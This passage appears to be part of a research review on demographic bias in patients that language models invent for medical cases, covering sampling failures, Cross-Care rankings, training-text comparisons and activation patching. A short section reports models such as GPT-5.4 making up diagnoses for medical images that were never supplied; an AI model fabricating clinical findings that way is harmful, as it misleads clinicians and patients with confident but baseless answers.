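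### Starting from the group instead of the disease

Researchers can also reverse the comparison by giving a model the patient's group and asking how ill the patient is. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough's study of depression, did this with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.7. Each model received descriptions of people who differed in race, gender identity, income and relationship status, and filled in the symptom questionnaire as each person. The instructions were to rely on statistical likelihood, and they named two federal sources of health data.

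In every group that Keough could compare with survey data, the simulated patients scored higher than the survey respondents, by 2.8 to 5.5 points on the 24-point scale. About 18% of the simulated patients reached the usual threshold for depression, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Some of the excess may be due to the prompt, which described a screening appointment, where people tend to score higher than in a household survey. Keough estimates that about half of the excess would remain in a comparison with ordinary primary-care patients.

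The differences between groups went wrong in both directions:

| Difference in average score | Real adults | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 |
| Low minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 |

Two of the racial gaps among real patients nearly disappeared among the invented ones. The gap between Black and White adults shrank to about +0.2 in GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, and reversed in Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-4.7, to −0.4 and −0.6. Keough doesn't claim that the models as a group reversed the gap, because the pooled estimate of −0.13 is consistent with zero.

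The models more than doubled the gap between income groups. But if we compare the low-income descriptions with real low-income adults on Medicaid, the real gap is about 3.3 points, and the models exaggerate it much less.

These results are consistent with the studies of invented patients. A model given a disease has to assign each patient to a single group, so a slight preference can produce a large surplus of patients from that group. If the model is given the group instead, it only has to produce a number, which can be similar for every group. Keough's study also covers only one condition, in which the real racial gaps are small. Still, anyone who used these simulated patients to study racial disparities in depression would probably miss them, whereas GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients would suggest a disparity far larger than the real one.

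### What is known about the newest models

No published study appears to have run the invented-patient test on models released in late 2026. Apart from those in Keough's depression study, the newest models in the studies above date from the first half of 2025. The size of the errors in current models is therefore unknown.

*Hearsay* (July 2026), a related experiment, suggests that at least one association lasted into newer models. It asked models to diagnose a medical image without supplying the image. The only real information was the patient's age, sex and race. GPT-5.4 made up diagnoses for all 36 combinations of patient and image type. When the missing image was a chest X-ray and the patient was a 32-year-old Black man or woman, it mostly named sarcoidosis. The disease is rare even among Black adults, so its prevalence doesn't justify that answer. Claude Opus 4.7 made up diagnoses for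 only 6 of the 36 combinations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did so.

Researchers now tend to write the case themselves and change only the patient's identity, as in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026). This method can show whether a patient's race or sex affects the treatment a model recommends, but not what kind of patient the model would invent.

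### Asking for a better mix

Zack and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the mix of patients that GPT-4 invents by changing the prompt. Asking it to consider how common the disease was in each group made little difference. A prompt to avoid bias changed the mix, but GPT-4 then produced too many women and too many Black patients across all the diseases, whatever the real figures were.

The second result makes sense if the model treated "avoid bias" as an instruction to include groups that people often leave out. For sarcoidosis, avoiding bias would have meant writing about fewer Black patients. Image generators may have a similar problem. Adobe's and Meta's drew both men and women with prostate cancer and with eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy. Wiegand and colleagues suspect the companies overcorrected for earlier biases.

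Xing and Gouliev gave GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 more explicit instructions, telling them to assign race according to the epidemiological distributions and to avoid stereotypes. For all ten diseases, the racial mix of every model's invented patients still differed significantly from that of real patients. The study had no version without the instructions, so it can't show whether they helped.

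For sarcoidosis, the paper reports p-values after a correction for multiple tests. Undoing the correction gives the same p-value for all five models, so they must have produced equivalent mixes of patients. The most likely explanation is that each model's 100 patients were all Black.

One practical reason such instructions fail is that the researchers sent each request separately, so the model had no access to the patients it had already written about. Even with the correct figure, such as 38% of patients being Black, it would have to choose each patient's race at random with the right probabilities, and language models are bad at that.

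Making the random choice outside the model is more reliable. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) takes basic details such as age and gender from a version of the population simulator Synthea that matches the UK population. GPT-4o then fills in the rest. This controls the mix of details from Synthea, but the model can still be repetitive about everything else. GPT-4o gave almost every patient a penicillin allergy until the developers changed the prompt.

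A medical school could do the same without special software. If it wants 38 Black patients among 100 sarcoidosis cases, it can list the patients first and ask the model to write one case for each.

### Does a typical patient excuse the skew?

Docking and colleagues raise an objection to their own test. A model asked for one case may write a prototypical one, as a textbook would, since the request doesn't call for a random draw. If it always wrote about the most common kind of patient, its output would be heavily skewed even if its information about who gets the disease was accurate.

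There is good evidence that models behave like this in general. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. It chose A in all 200 attempts. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so the instruction affected its choice, but it could not reproduce the requested proportions. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of attempts.

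In some tests, the model gave one answer such a high probability that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2. This may be why changing the temperature made so little difference to the patients GPT-4 invented.

The later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot seems to make the problem worse. In all three families of models that Jang and colleagues compared, the chatbot version was further from the requested probabilities than the original. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this to a preference for familiar text among the people who rate answers during that training. But according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models instead give answers that are too varied for some tasks.

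The objection is therefore plausible, but it can only explain why models over-represent the group that really is most common. It doesn't explain why Ernie made 79% of its hypertension patients men, when most people with hypertension in the Chinese survey are women. Nor does it explain why GPT-4 made heart failure patients men nine times out of ten, when only about half are. The heart failure result might be an arbitrary choice, like picking 42 when asked for a random number. But GPT-4 erred towards men in 14 of 15 heart conditions, as well as in COVID-19 and colon cancer, which looks more like a tendency to treat men as the default patient.

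Race is an even clearer test. White Americans outnumber Black Americans by about 4.8 to 1, so Black patients can outnumber White patients only if a disease is more than 4.8 times as common among Black people. That is impossible for hypertension, because well over a fifth of White adults have it and the rate among Black adults would have to exceed 100%. A model that always chose the most common patient would therefore write about too few Black people with hypertension, but both models that Docking and colleagues tested wrote about too many.

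In the models' defense, "typical" could mean characteristic rather than most common. Textbooks often describe a patient whose background should make a doctor think of the disease, which would explain why a model produced a Black patient for hypertension. On that reading, the model is still reproducing a teaching convention that exaggerates differences between groups, which is close to what critics mean by a stereotype.

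Keough tested the objection that the models were describing a typical person, not an average one. In that case, the fair comparison would be with the most common score among real adults, which is 0. The simulated patients' most common score was 8. By this comparison, the models' error grows from about 4 points to about 7.

### When the excuse is good enough

How much the objection matters depends on how people use the cases. A lecturer who wants one example of sarcoidosis can reasonably use a case about a Black woman. A collection of cases for testing software may not need a realistic mix of patients either, if its makers disclose that the mix is unrealistic. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a set of artificial records for evaluating medical AI, states that its mix of diseases does not match a real population and warns against using it for epidemiology or for training models.

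An invented patient can be a reasonable example on its own, but many of them together can misrepresent who has a disease. This matters when people treat the cases as a population, for example to train another model, or when many people each ask for one case. If 500 lecturers each asked GPT-4 for a patient with sarcoidosis, each could reasonably use the one they got, but about 483 of the patients would be Black. Students across the country would then get a distorted picture of who has the disease.

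The usual checks would probably not catch a set of cases in which nearly all the patients belong to one group. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of teaching materials written by language models, most of which relied on small panels of experts to judge quality. An expert can see that a case is medically wrong, but finding this imbalance requires counting the patients across the whole set.

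The objection also cannot explain errors that models make when they are given a patient instead of inventing one. Zack and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a sexually active teenager with a sore throat and changed only the race and gender. The correct diagnosis was infectious mononucleosis, a common viral infection. GPT-4 ranked it first for every White patient but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the others, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. Krieger and colleagues changed the gender in 50 real notes about heart patients, and GPT-4o's accuracy differed significantly in 11 of them. It was less accurate for women in eight and for men in three.

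### Prompts that could tell the explanations apart

The studies of invented patients asked for one case at a time, so they can't show whether a model has a wrong estimate of who has a disease or is unable to produce a varied set of patients. Other requests to the same model could distinguish these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for sarcoidosis if the model writes almost entirely about Black patients in the standard test.

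| Request | If the model knows the real mix but always picks one type | If the model has a false belief about the mix |
|---|---|---|
| State the percentage of US patients who are Black | About 38% | Far above 38% |
| Write 30 cases in one answer that reflect US patients | About 11 Black patients | Far more than 11 |
| Write one case, given the real percentages | Still nearly always the same group | Closer to the real mix |
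| Write one case set in a fictional country where 90% of patients are White | Nearly always a White patient | Nearly always a White patient, if it accepts the premise |

The last request tests whether the model responds to the figures at all. If it still wrote about Black patients, neither explanation would be enough to account for the result, and the link between the group and the disease would be strong enough to override the instructions.

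Jang and colleagues' results suggest that the first two requests would be worthwhile. When they asked GPT-4o to describe the requested probabilities or write out a list of examples, the average error fell from 0.52 to 0.03. The error is the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. This test was easy because the prompt supplied the probabilities. In a harder test, based on opinion surveys, the model had to know the answers itself. Its error was 0.22 when it gave the overall distribution and 0.46 when it answered as one simulated person at a time. Asking for disease statistics is more like the second test, so a model's stated percentages would probably be more accurate than its invented patients but still noticeably inaccurate.

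Asking a model for a list of patients also has problems. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which tests whether models can produce random numbers, found that asking for a list usually helped but made one small model worse. It limited lists to 35 items because models skipped numbers or stopped early in longer ones. A model might also include each race equally often whatever the disease, so researchers should test diseases whose real patients differ widely in racial makeup. If the proportions in the lists stayed the same across diseases, the model would be balancing the lists without using what it learned about each disease.

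Letting the model leave out the patient's demographic group also helps. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, wrote 50 cases in which the patient's sex should not affect the diagnosis, removed all references to sex, and asked four models to guess it. Every model labelled all the cardiology patients male and all the rheumatology patients female. When the researchers allowed the models to decline, GPT-4o-mini declined every time, and the others did so in 58% to 84% of cases at the middle temperature setting.

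Forcing a model to guess exaggerates weak preferences, and the standard test forces a similar choice by requiring demographic details. Researchers could run the test with and without that requirement and report how often the model names a demographic group when not required to.

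## Testing whether the training text explains what models do

When a model exaggerates who has a disease, the exaggeration may come from its training text, from what the model does with that text, or from both. Telling these apart takes three figures for the same disease and group, which are the group's share of real cases, its share of the mentions in the training text and its share of the model's output. One formula connects them:

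output share ÷ case share = (mention share ÷ case share) × (output share ÷ mention share)

The first factor on the right is the text's representation ratio. The second measures how far the model departs from the text. In the earlier example, group B had 43% of the cases and 70% of the mentions. If a model trained on that text assigned 91% of its invented patients to group B, it would over-represent the group by a factor of 2.1. The text would account for a factor of 1.6 and the model for a further factor of 1.3.

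The mention share is usually missing because most developers keep their training text secret. Researchers can count mentions in a similar public collection, but then any difference between text and output may arise because the model learned from something else. The test therefore needs models such as Pythia, Mamba and OLMo, whose developers disclosed what they trained on. Even for these models, the mention share is often missing. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* compares the fictional sarcoidosis patients OLMo generated with US cases but doesn't count mentions in OLMo's training text, so we can't tell how much of the model's excess of Black patients was already in that text.

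### Cross-Care's test of Pythia and Mamba

Chen and colleagues tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion. They wrote ten sentence templates, each stating that a disease is common in a group, and filled them in with every combination of 89 diseases and the demographic groups. The models gave each one a score reflecting how probable the sentence was. The team averaged the scores over the ten templates and ranked the groups for each disease. They then used Kendall's tau to compare this ranking with the groups' rankings by mentions in the Pile and, for the 15 diseases with figures, by US disease rates.

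Agreement with the disease rates was near zero for models of every size. Agreement with the text was usually higher, particularly for gender, as one would expect if the models had learned from the text and not from health statistics. But the models' rankings still often differed from the text's. White terms come first in the Pile for nearly every disease, whereas the models often put Black people first. Nearly all the models' rankings had Hispanic people second from last, where the text has Indigenous people for 86 diseases. Only the last place matched well, with Pacific Islanders at the bottom of both.

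Two further results suggest that the models do not simply copy the text. The larger models generally followed the text's gender pattern less closely than the smaller ones. The models also agreed with the text no better on diseases it mentions often than on diseases it mentions rarely. These results support a much weaker claim than the one in Chen and colleagues' introduction, which says that differences in the text align with the models' scores whatever the model's size.

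The counts are also slightly mismatched to the Mamba models, which were trained on the Pile with duplicates. The team counted mentions in the version without duplicates, which suits the Pythia models they used.

### What the near-zero agreement means

One of the ten templates is "[disease] patients are usually [group]". Whether this sentence is true depends on each group's share of cases, but Chen and colleagues check it against a ranking of each group's rate of disease. For diabetes, a model that correctly favoured White people on this sentence would appear to have ranked the group with the lowest rate first.

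Because of this mismatch, a model that ranked the five groups in exactly the order of their case shares, as estimated from Cross-Care's rates and the census population shares, would have an average tau of −0.06 against the rates over the 15 diseases. Chen and colleagues also found an average tau of −0.06 when they extended the test to other models and languages. A score near zero therefore can't be used to tell whether a model has learned nothing about a disease or has correctly learned how the groups rank by number of cases.

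That alone doesn't account for the models' poor match with real rates, because most of the other templates are about rates or risk, for example "[group] patients have a higher risk of developing [disease]". A model that had learned the rates should do well on these templates, which make up most of the average. So the result is decent evidence that the models don't rank groups by their rate of disease, but it only weakly supports the broader conclusion that they lack any grounding in real prevalence. Scoring the templates about case shares against case shares, and those about rates or risk against rates, would be a more informative test.

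A bigger problem is that the rankings hardly change from one disease to the next. In the paper's table for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from outside the Pythia and Mamba families, Asian people come first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases, and the groups appear in only three different orders. This is wrong by both number of cases and rate, since White people have the most cases of every disease and Asian people don't have the highest rate of any. Asian people probably come first for everything from deafness to heart attacks because of the word "Asian", not because of the diseases. "Asian patients" may be a more probable phrase than "Hispanic patients" in sentences of this kind.

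The gender results show the same thing more plainly. Men have the higher rate for nine of the 15 diseases and women for six, so a model that always ranked men first would get an average tau of (9 − 6) ÷ 15, or 0.20. Several models score exactly 0.20 in French and Spanish. A model that always ranked women first would get −0.20, which is also common in the tables.

Researchers can correct the scores in the same way that relative association corrects counts, by subtracting each group's average score across all the diseases from its score for each disease. This removes the effect that the word for the group has on its own and shows which diseases the group scores higher than usual for. Chen and colleagues have published the scores, so anyone could do this.

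### Chat training, medical text and other languages

The same paper examines how later training on example answers, people's preferences between answers, or medical text affects the rankings. The table shows results for two families of models with English templates.

| Model | Added training | Diseases with Black people first (of 89) | Average tau against rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | None | 70 | −0.17 |
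| Llama 2 70B Chat | Human feedback | 86 | −0.17 |
| Tulu 2 | Example answers | 65 | −0.14 |
| Tulu 2 DPO | Preferences | 54 | −0.14 |
| Meditron | Medical text | 60 | −0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 51 | −0.20 |
| Mistral Instruct | Human feedback | 62 | −0.12 |
| Zephyr | Preferences | 6 | −0.13 |
| BioMistral | Medical text | 74 | −0.05 |

White people ranked first for almost all the remaining diseases. Added training could greatly change which group ranked first, as it did for Zephyr, without bringing the ranking much closer to actual disease rates. Training on medical text moved the two model families in opposite directions: Black people ranked first for more diseases in BioMistral and for fewer in Meditron. Medical writing also mentions some patients' race more often than others', so training on it does not necessarily bring a model's rankings closer to the actual rates.

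Chen and colleagues write that every alignment method reduced Llama 2's preference for Black people in English, but in their own table the number rose from 70 to 86 for the chat version. They also conclude that no method made the models more accurate. That is fair for race, but Llama 2's tau for gender rose from −0.60 to 0.33 after chat training, meaning it ranked the sexes correctly for 10 of the 15 diseases instead of 3. Guessing would get seven or eight right, so the improvement reflects the odd starting point more than medical knowledge.

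Changing the language had a larger effect than most of the added training. Llama 2 70B ranked Black people first for 70 diseases in English and all 89 in Spanish, but ranked White people first for all 89 in Chinese and French. Qwen 1.5, a Chinese model, mostly ranked Asian people first in English and Chinese and Black people first in Spanish and French. The team has no good explanation. They suspect that the mix of text in pretraining matters most, because chat training mainly changed the rankings in the language of its examples. They may be right, but the translated group words also differ in how common they are and how naturally they fit the sentence. Because Llama 2 ranked the same group first for all 89 diseases in three of the languages, and that group changed with the language, its rankings seem more likely to reflect wording than anything the model learned about the diseases.

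### GPT-4 and a substitute for its training text

Hansen and colleagues compared their counts from RedPajama with the US figures and with the patients that GPT-4 had invented for Zack and colleagues. For hypertension in Black patients and hepatitis B in Asian patients, they found a slight excess in the text and a very large one in GPT-4's output. GPT-4's excess of Black patients was also far larger than the text's for prostate cancer, HIV/AIDS, lupus and sarcoidosis.

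For tuberculosis, the training text has too few mentions of Hispanic and Asian people near the disease, but GPT-4 over-represented Hispanic patients and wrote about relatively many Asian ones.

The tendency to always write about the most likely patient could explain some of this. Black terms outnumber White terms across the 18 diseases in RedPajama, so a model with that tendency could write only about Black patients even if it had learned the text's proportions perfectly. This might explain the hypertension results. It probably can't explain the hepatitis B results, because Asian people make up about a fifth of cases and the text overrepresents them only slightly, so they would be far from the most mentioned group. It also can't explain why GPT-4 wrote about too many Hispanic patients with tuberculosis when the text mentions too few.

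Hansen and colleagues offer two other explanations. A model may learn a strong association from a small part of the text. One textbook sentence stating that a group is at high risk of a disease could influence the model more than a hundred passages that merely mention the group near the disease. Or the model may connect a group with a disease through a third idea, such as poverty. If the text links tuberculosis with poverty, and poverty with Hispanic people, the model could combine the two links even though "Hispanic" and "tuberculosis" seldom appear together. The second explanation fits the tuberculosis result well, but nobody has tested it.

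OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4's training text. RedPajama probably overlaps with it a good deal, but the parts that differ could include the medical sources that matter most. Comparing GPT-4 with RedPajama therefore can't show that GPT-4 amplified the links between diseases and demographic groups in its training text.

### A clinical model compared with its own corpus

The ClinicalBERT audit avoids that problem because the model learned from hospital notes that researchers can obtain. The model's associations ran opposite to those in the notes in 7 of 12 combinations of a word and a group. The audit concludes that the bias comes mostly from the model itself and that rebalancing the training text would probably not be enough to remove it.

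Seven of the model's 12 associations point in the opposite direction from the corpus, but about 6 would do so by chance if the two were unrelated. The result therefore suggests no relationship rather than a reversal. A second test found 7 contradictions among 8 significant results, but 6 of those 7 involve the same three words, each counted once for Black men and once for Black women.

The corpus frequencies may also be unreliable. All the rates for Hispanic patients are multiples of about 4.17 per 10,000 words, which is the rate for a word that appears once in 2,400 words. If the sample was that small, the rate for "refused" is based on three occurrences. The audit also compares how often a word appears anywhere in a group's notes with the model's predictions for a gap in a particular sentence. A word can be common in the notes overall and still be unlikely in that sentence.

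### When the text and the prompt don't match

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, show how much that kind of mismatch can matter. They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator that learned from public pairs of images and captions. For 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in the training images whose captions named the occupation with the share in images generated from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They defined amplification as the change in distance from an even split:

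amplification = |% women in generated images − 50| − |% women in training images − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training images for "engineer" and 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. Amplification averaged 12.57 points over all occupations and prompts.

But about 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, and the prompts never did. Captions were also more likely to state it when the person's gender was unusual for the job, as with 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Captions that didn't mention gender resemble the prompts more closely. For engineers, only 10% of the images with such captions showed women, and the model did not amplify the gender imbalance relative to those images.

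Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were progressively closer to the prompts:

| Training captions used | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

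The last figure is low partly because many captions specified which gender to draw. For captions that did not, it was 2.05, still only a sixth of the original estimate. The method leaves out occupations where the model reversed the direction of the imbalance, so it would exclude a case like Hispanic patients and tuberculosis from the average.

The lesson also applies to diseases, but a reader can't see a patient's race if the text doesn't mention it, whereas an image shows a person who looks like a man or a woman even if the caption doesn't say so. Suppose a text describes 600 White and 400 Black patients with a disease, and its writers state race at the rates found for mechanics, 30% for White patients and 68% for Black patients. They would then state the race of 180 White and 272 Black patients. Black patients would be 40% of all the patients, 60% of those whose race is stated and 23% of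 the rest.

Which of these a model should reproduce depends on the request. Zack and colleagues asked for demographic details in their prompts, so the closest match in the training text is a case description that states them. A model that made 60% of its patients Black would match such descriptions. It would over-represent Black patients by half compared with the real cases, 40% of which are in Black patients, but it would not have amplified the association in its training text.

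Counts of every group term near a disease match neither kind of request, because they mix case descriptions with risk statistics, biographies and mentions of white blood cells. This may also help explain why Pythia and Mamba often ranked Black people above White people when counts from the Pile didn't. Cross-Care's templates are claims that a disease is more common in some group, and writers may make such claims about Black patients more often than about White ones, even where White terms are more numerous overall. A researcher could check this by collecting only sentences of that form from the Pile and counting the groups in them.

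### Where a model stores a patient's sex and race

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* studies the link by looking inside a chat version of OLMo, which made 98% of its sarcoidosis patients and 94% of its multiple sclerosis patients women. The researchers used activation patching, which means copying the numbers a model computes at one point while reading one text and pasting them in while it reads another. They copied the numbers for "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them at the end of the disease's name in a request for a patient case.

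Inserting numbers at a single place in the middle of the network was enough to change the patients' gender. When the team doubled the inserted numbers, all 1,000 patients became men and the text remained fluent, but the undoubled numbers had no such effect. Numbers taken from the name of a disease could also change gender. Those from "prostate" in a request about prostate cancer turned the patients into men, and those from "preeclampsia" raised the share of women among colon cancer patients from 8% to 96% without doubling. The numbers from "prostate" also worked outside medicine, where they changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar jobs.

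Race was more spread out across the model's layers than gender, with both early and middle layers affecting it. Changing one layer had less effect than it had for gender. Changing several neighbouring layers together worked better, but still only partly.

These results suggest that the model attaches a sex to a disease's name while it is still reading the request, so the skew is less likely to be only an accident of word choice in the answer. The stored information also affects other tasks. The team removed gender words from 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. Inserting the signal for "female" produced 3.5 percentage points more positive answers than inserting the signal for "male". The signal for "Black" produced about 8 points more than the signal for "White", although the gap between Black and White varied a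 lot with the wording of the question.

None of this shows how the model acquired the association. A model could store an association in the same place whether it matches the training text or exaggerates it.

### Following an association through training

Researchers can get closer to the origin of a model's bias by testing copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues did this for general stereotypes, not diseases, in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026). They recorded which sentence each copy favoured in pairs that differ in one description, such as whether Italy is full of lazy or diligent people. They then used mutual information, the logarithmic measure that Kilgarriff describes, to measure how much more strongly the group was associated with the stereotyped word than with its opposite in the model's training text.

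At the start of training, there was no connection between the training text and what the models did. The connection became consistently significant from about step 2,000 in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and in OLMo 2 it held through the rest of pretraining and the chat training. OLMo 2's smallest model acquired most of its bias in the first 7% of pretraining, while it was also learning the basics of English.

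This is better evidence than Cross-Care's that the training text influences models, possibly because the methods differ. Yahia and colleagues adjusted for word frequency and sentence length, so a group couldn't score well merely because its name was common. Their measure of the text also discounts common words, whereas Cross-Care used raw counts. A natural next step would be to apply their method to Cross-Care's diseases and groups.

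But a correlation can't show that the co-occurrences caused the bias. Writers who often put two words together also express the same idea through examples, jokes and stories, which counts of word pairs don't capture.

### Changing the text and training again

The most direct test is to alter the training text and see whether the model changes. Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models of the same size trained on different collections of text. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests of stereotypes, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Mixing two collections could produce more bias than either alone. On one test, the models favoured the stereotype in 61.0% of pairs after training on one collection, 61.9% after training on another, and 63.5% after training on a mix of one part of the first to three parts of the second.

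Some of this is probably noise. The team compared ten Pythia models that differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training text. The overall score on the other test varied by about 4 points across these models, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. The largest effect of filtering that the team highlights is 3.7 points on the same test. Anyone who retrains a model on altered text therefore needs several runs of each version, because a difference between two single runs may be noise.

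Swapping whole collections also changes thousands of things at once. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a more precise procedure. The researcher picks test questions, finds the training documents that seem relevant to them, edits those documents, and resumes training from a saved copy of the model. A second copy trains on the same stretch of text without the edits. Because their training differs only in the edited documents, a difference in their answers comes from the edits. Resuming from a saved copy also takes far less computation than training a model from the beginning.

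In one experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions, to see whether this would weaken the model's tendency to match pronouns with stereotyped jobs. In another, they broke up co-occurring pairs such as "France" and "Paris". They conclude that their results add to the evidence linking co-occurrence with what models do, but that the documents found by searching for co-occurring terms don't fully explain a model's knowledge or biases.

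No published study appears to have done this for diseases and demographic groups, but it would be feasible with OLMo or Pythia. A researcher could take the passages that mention a sarcoidosis patient's race, change some Black patients to White until the proportions match US cases, resume training, and compare the invented patients or the template scores before and after. If the share of Black patients fell towards 38%, the passages would have been a cause of the excess. If it barely moved, the association would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from statements about risk or from indirect links like the one through poverty.

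The timing of the edit would matter. If models acquire such associations as early as Yahia and colleagues found for stereotypes, a copy saved late in training would already link sarcoidosis with Black patients, and a short stretch of edited text might not undo that. The researcher would do better to start from an early copy and edit all the text that follows, though this requires more training. The edits are also harder to make than pronoun swaps. Changing "Black" to "White" near a disease name requires knowing whether the word describes a patient, so the passages need the same checking as they would for a trustworthy count.
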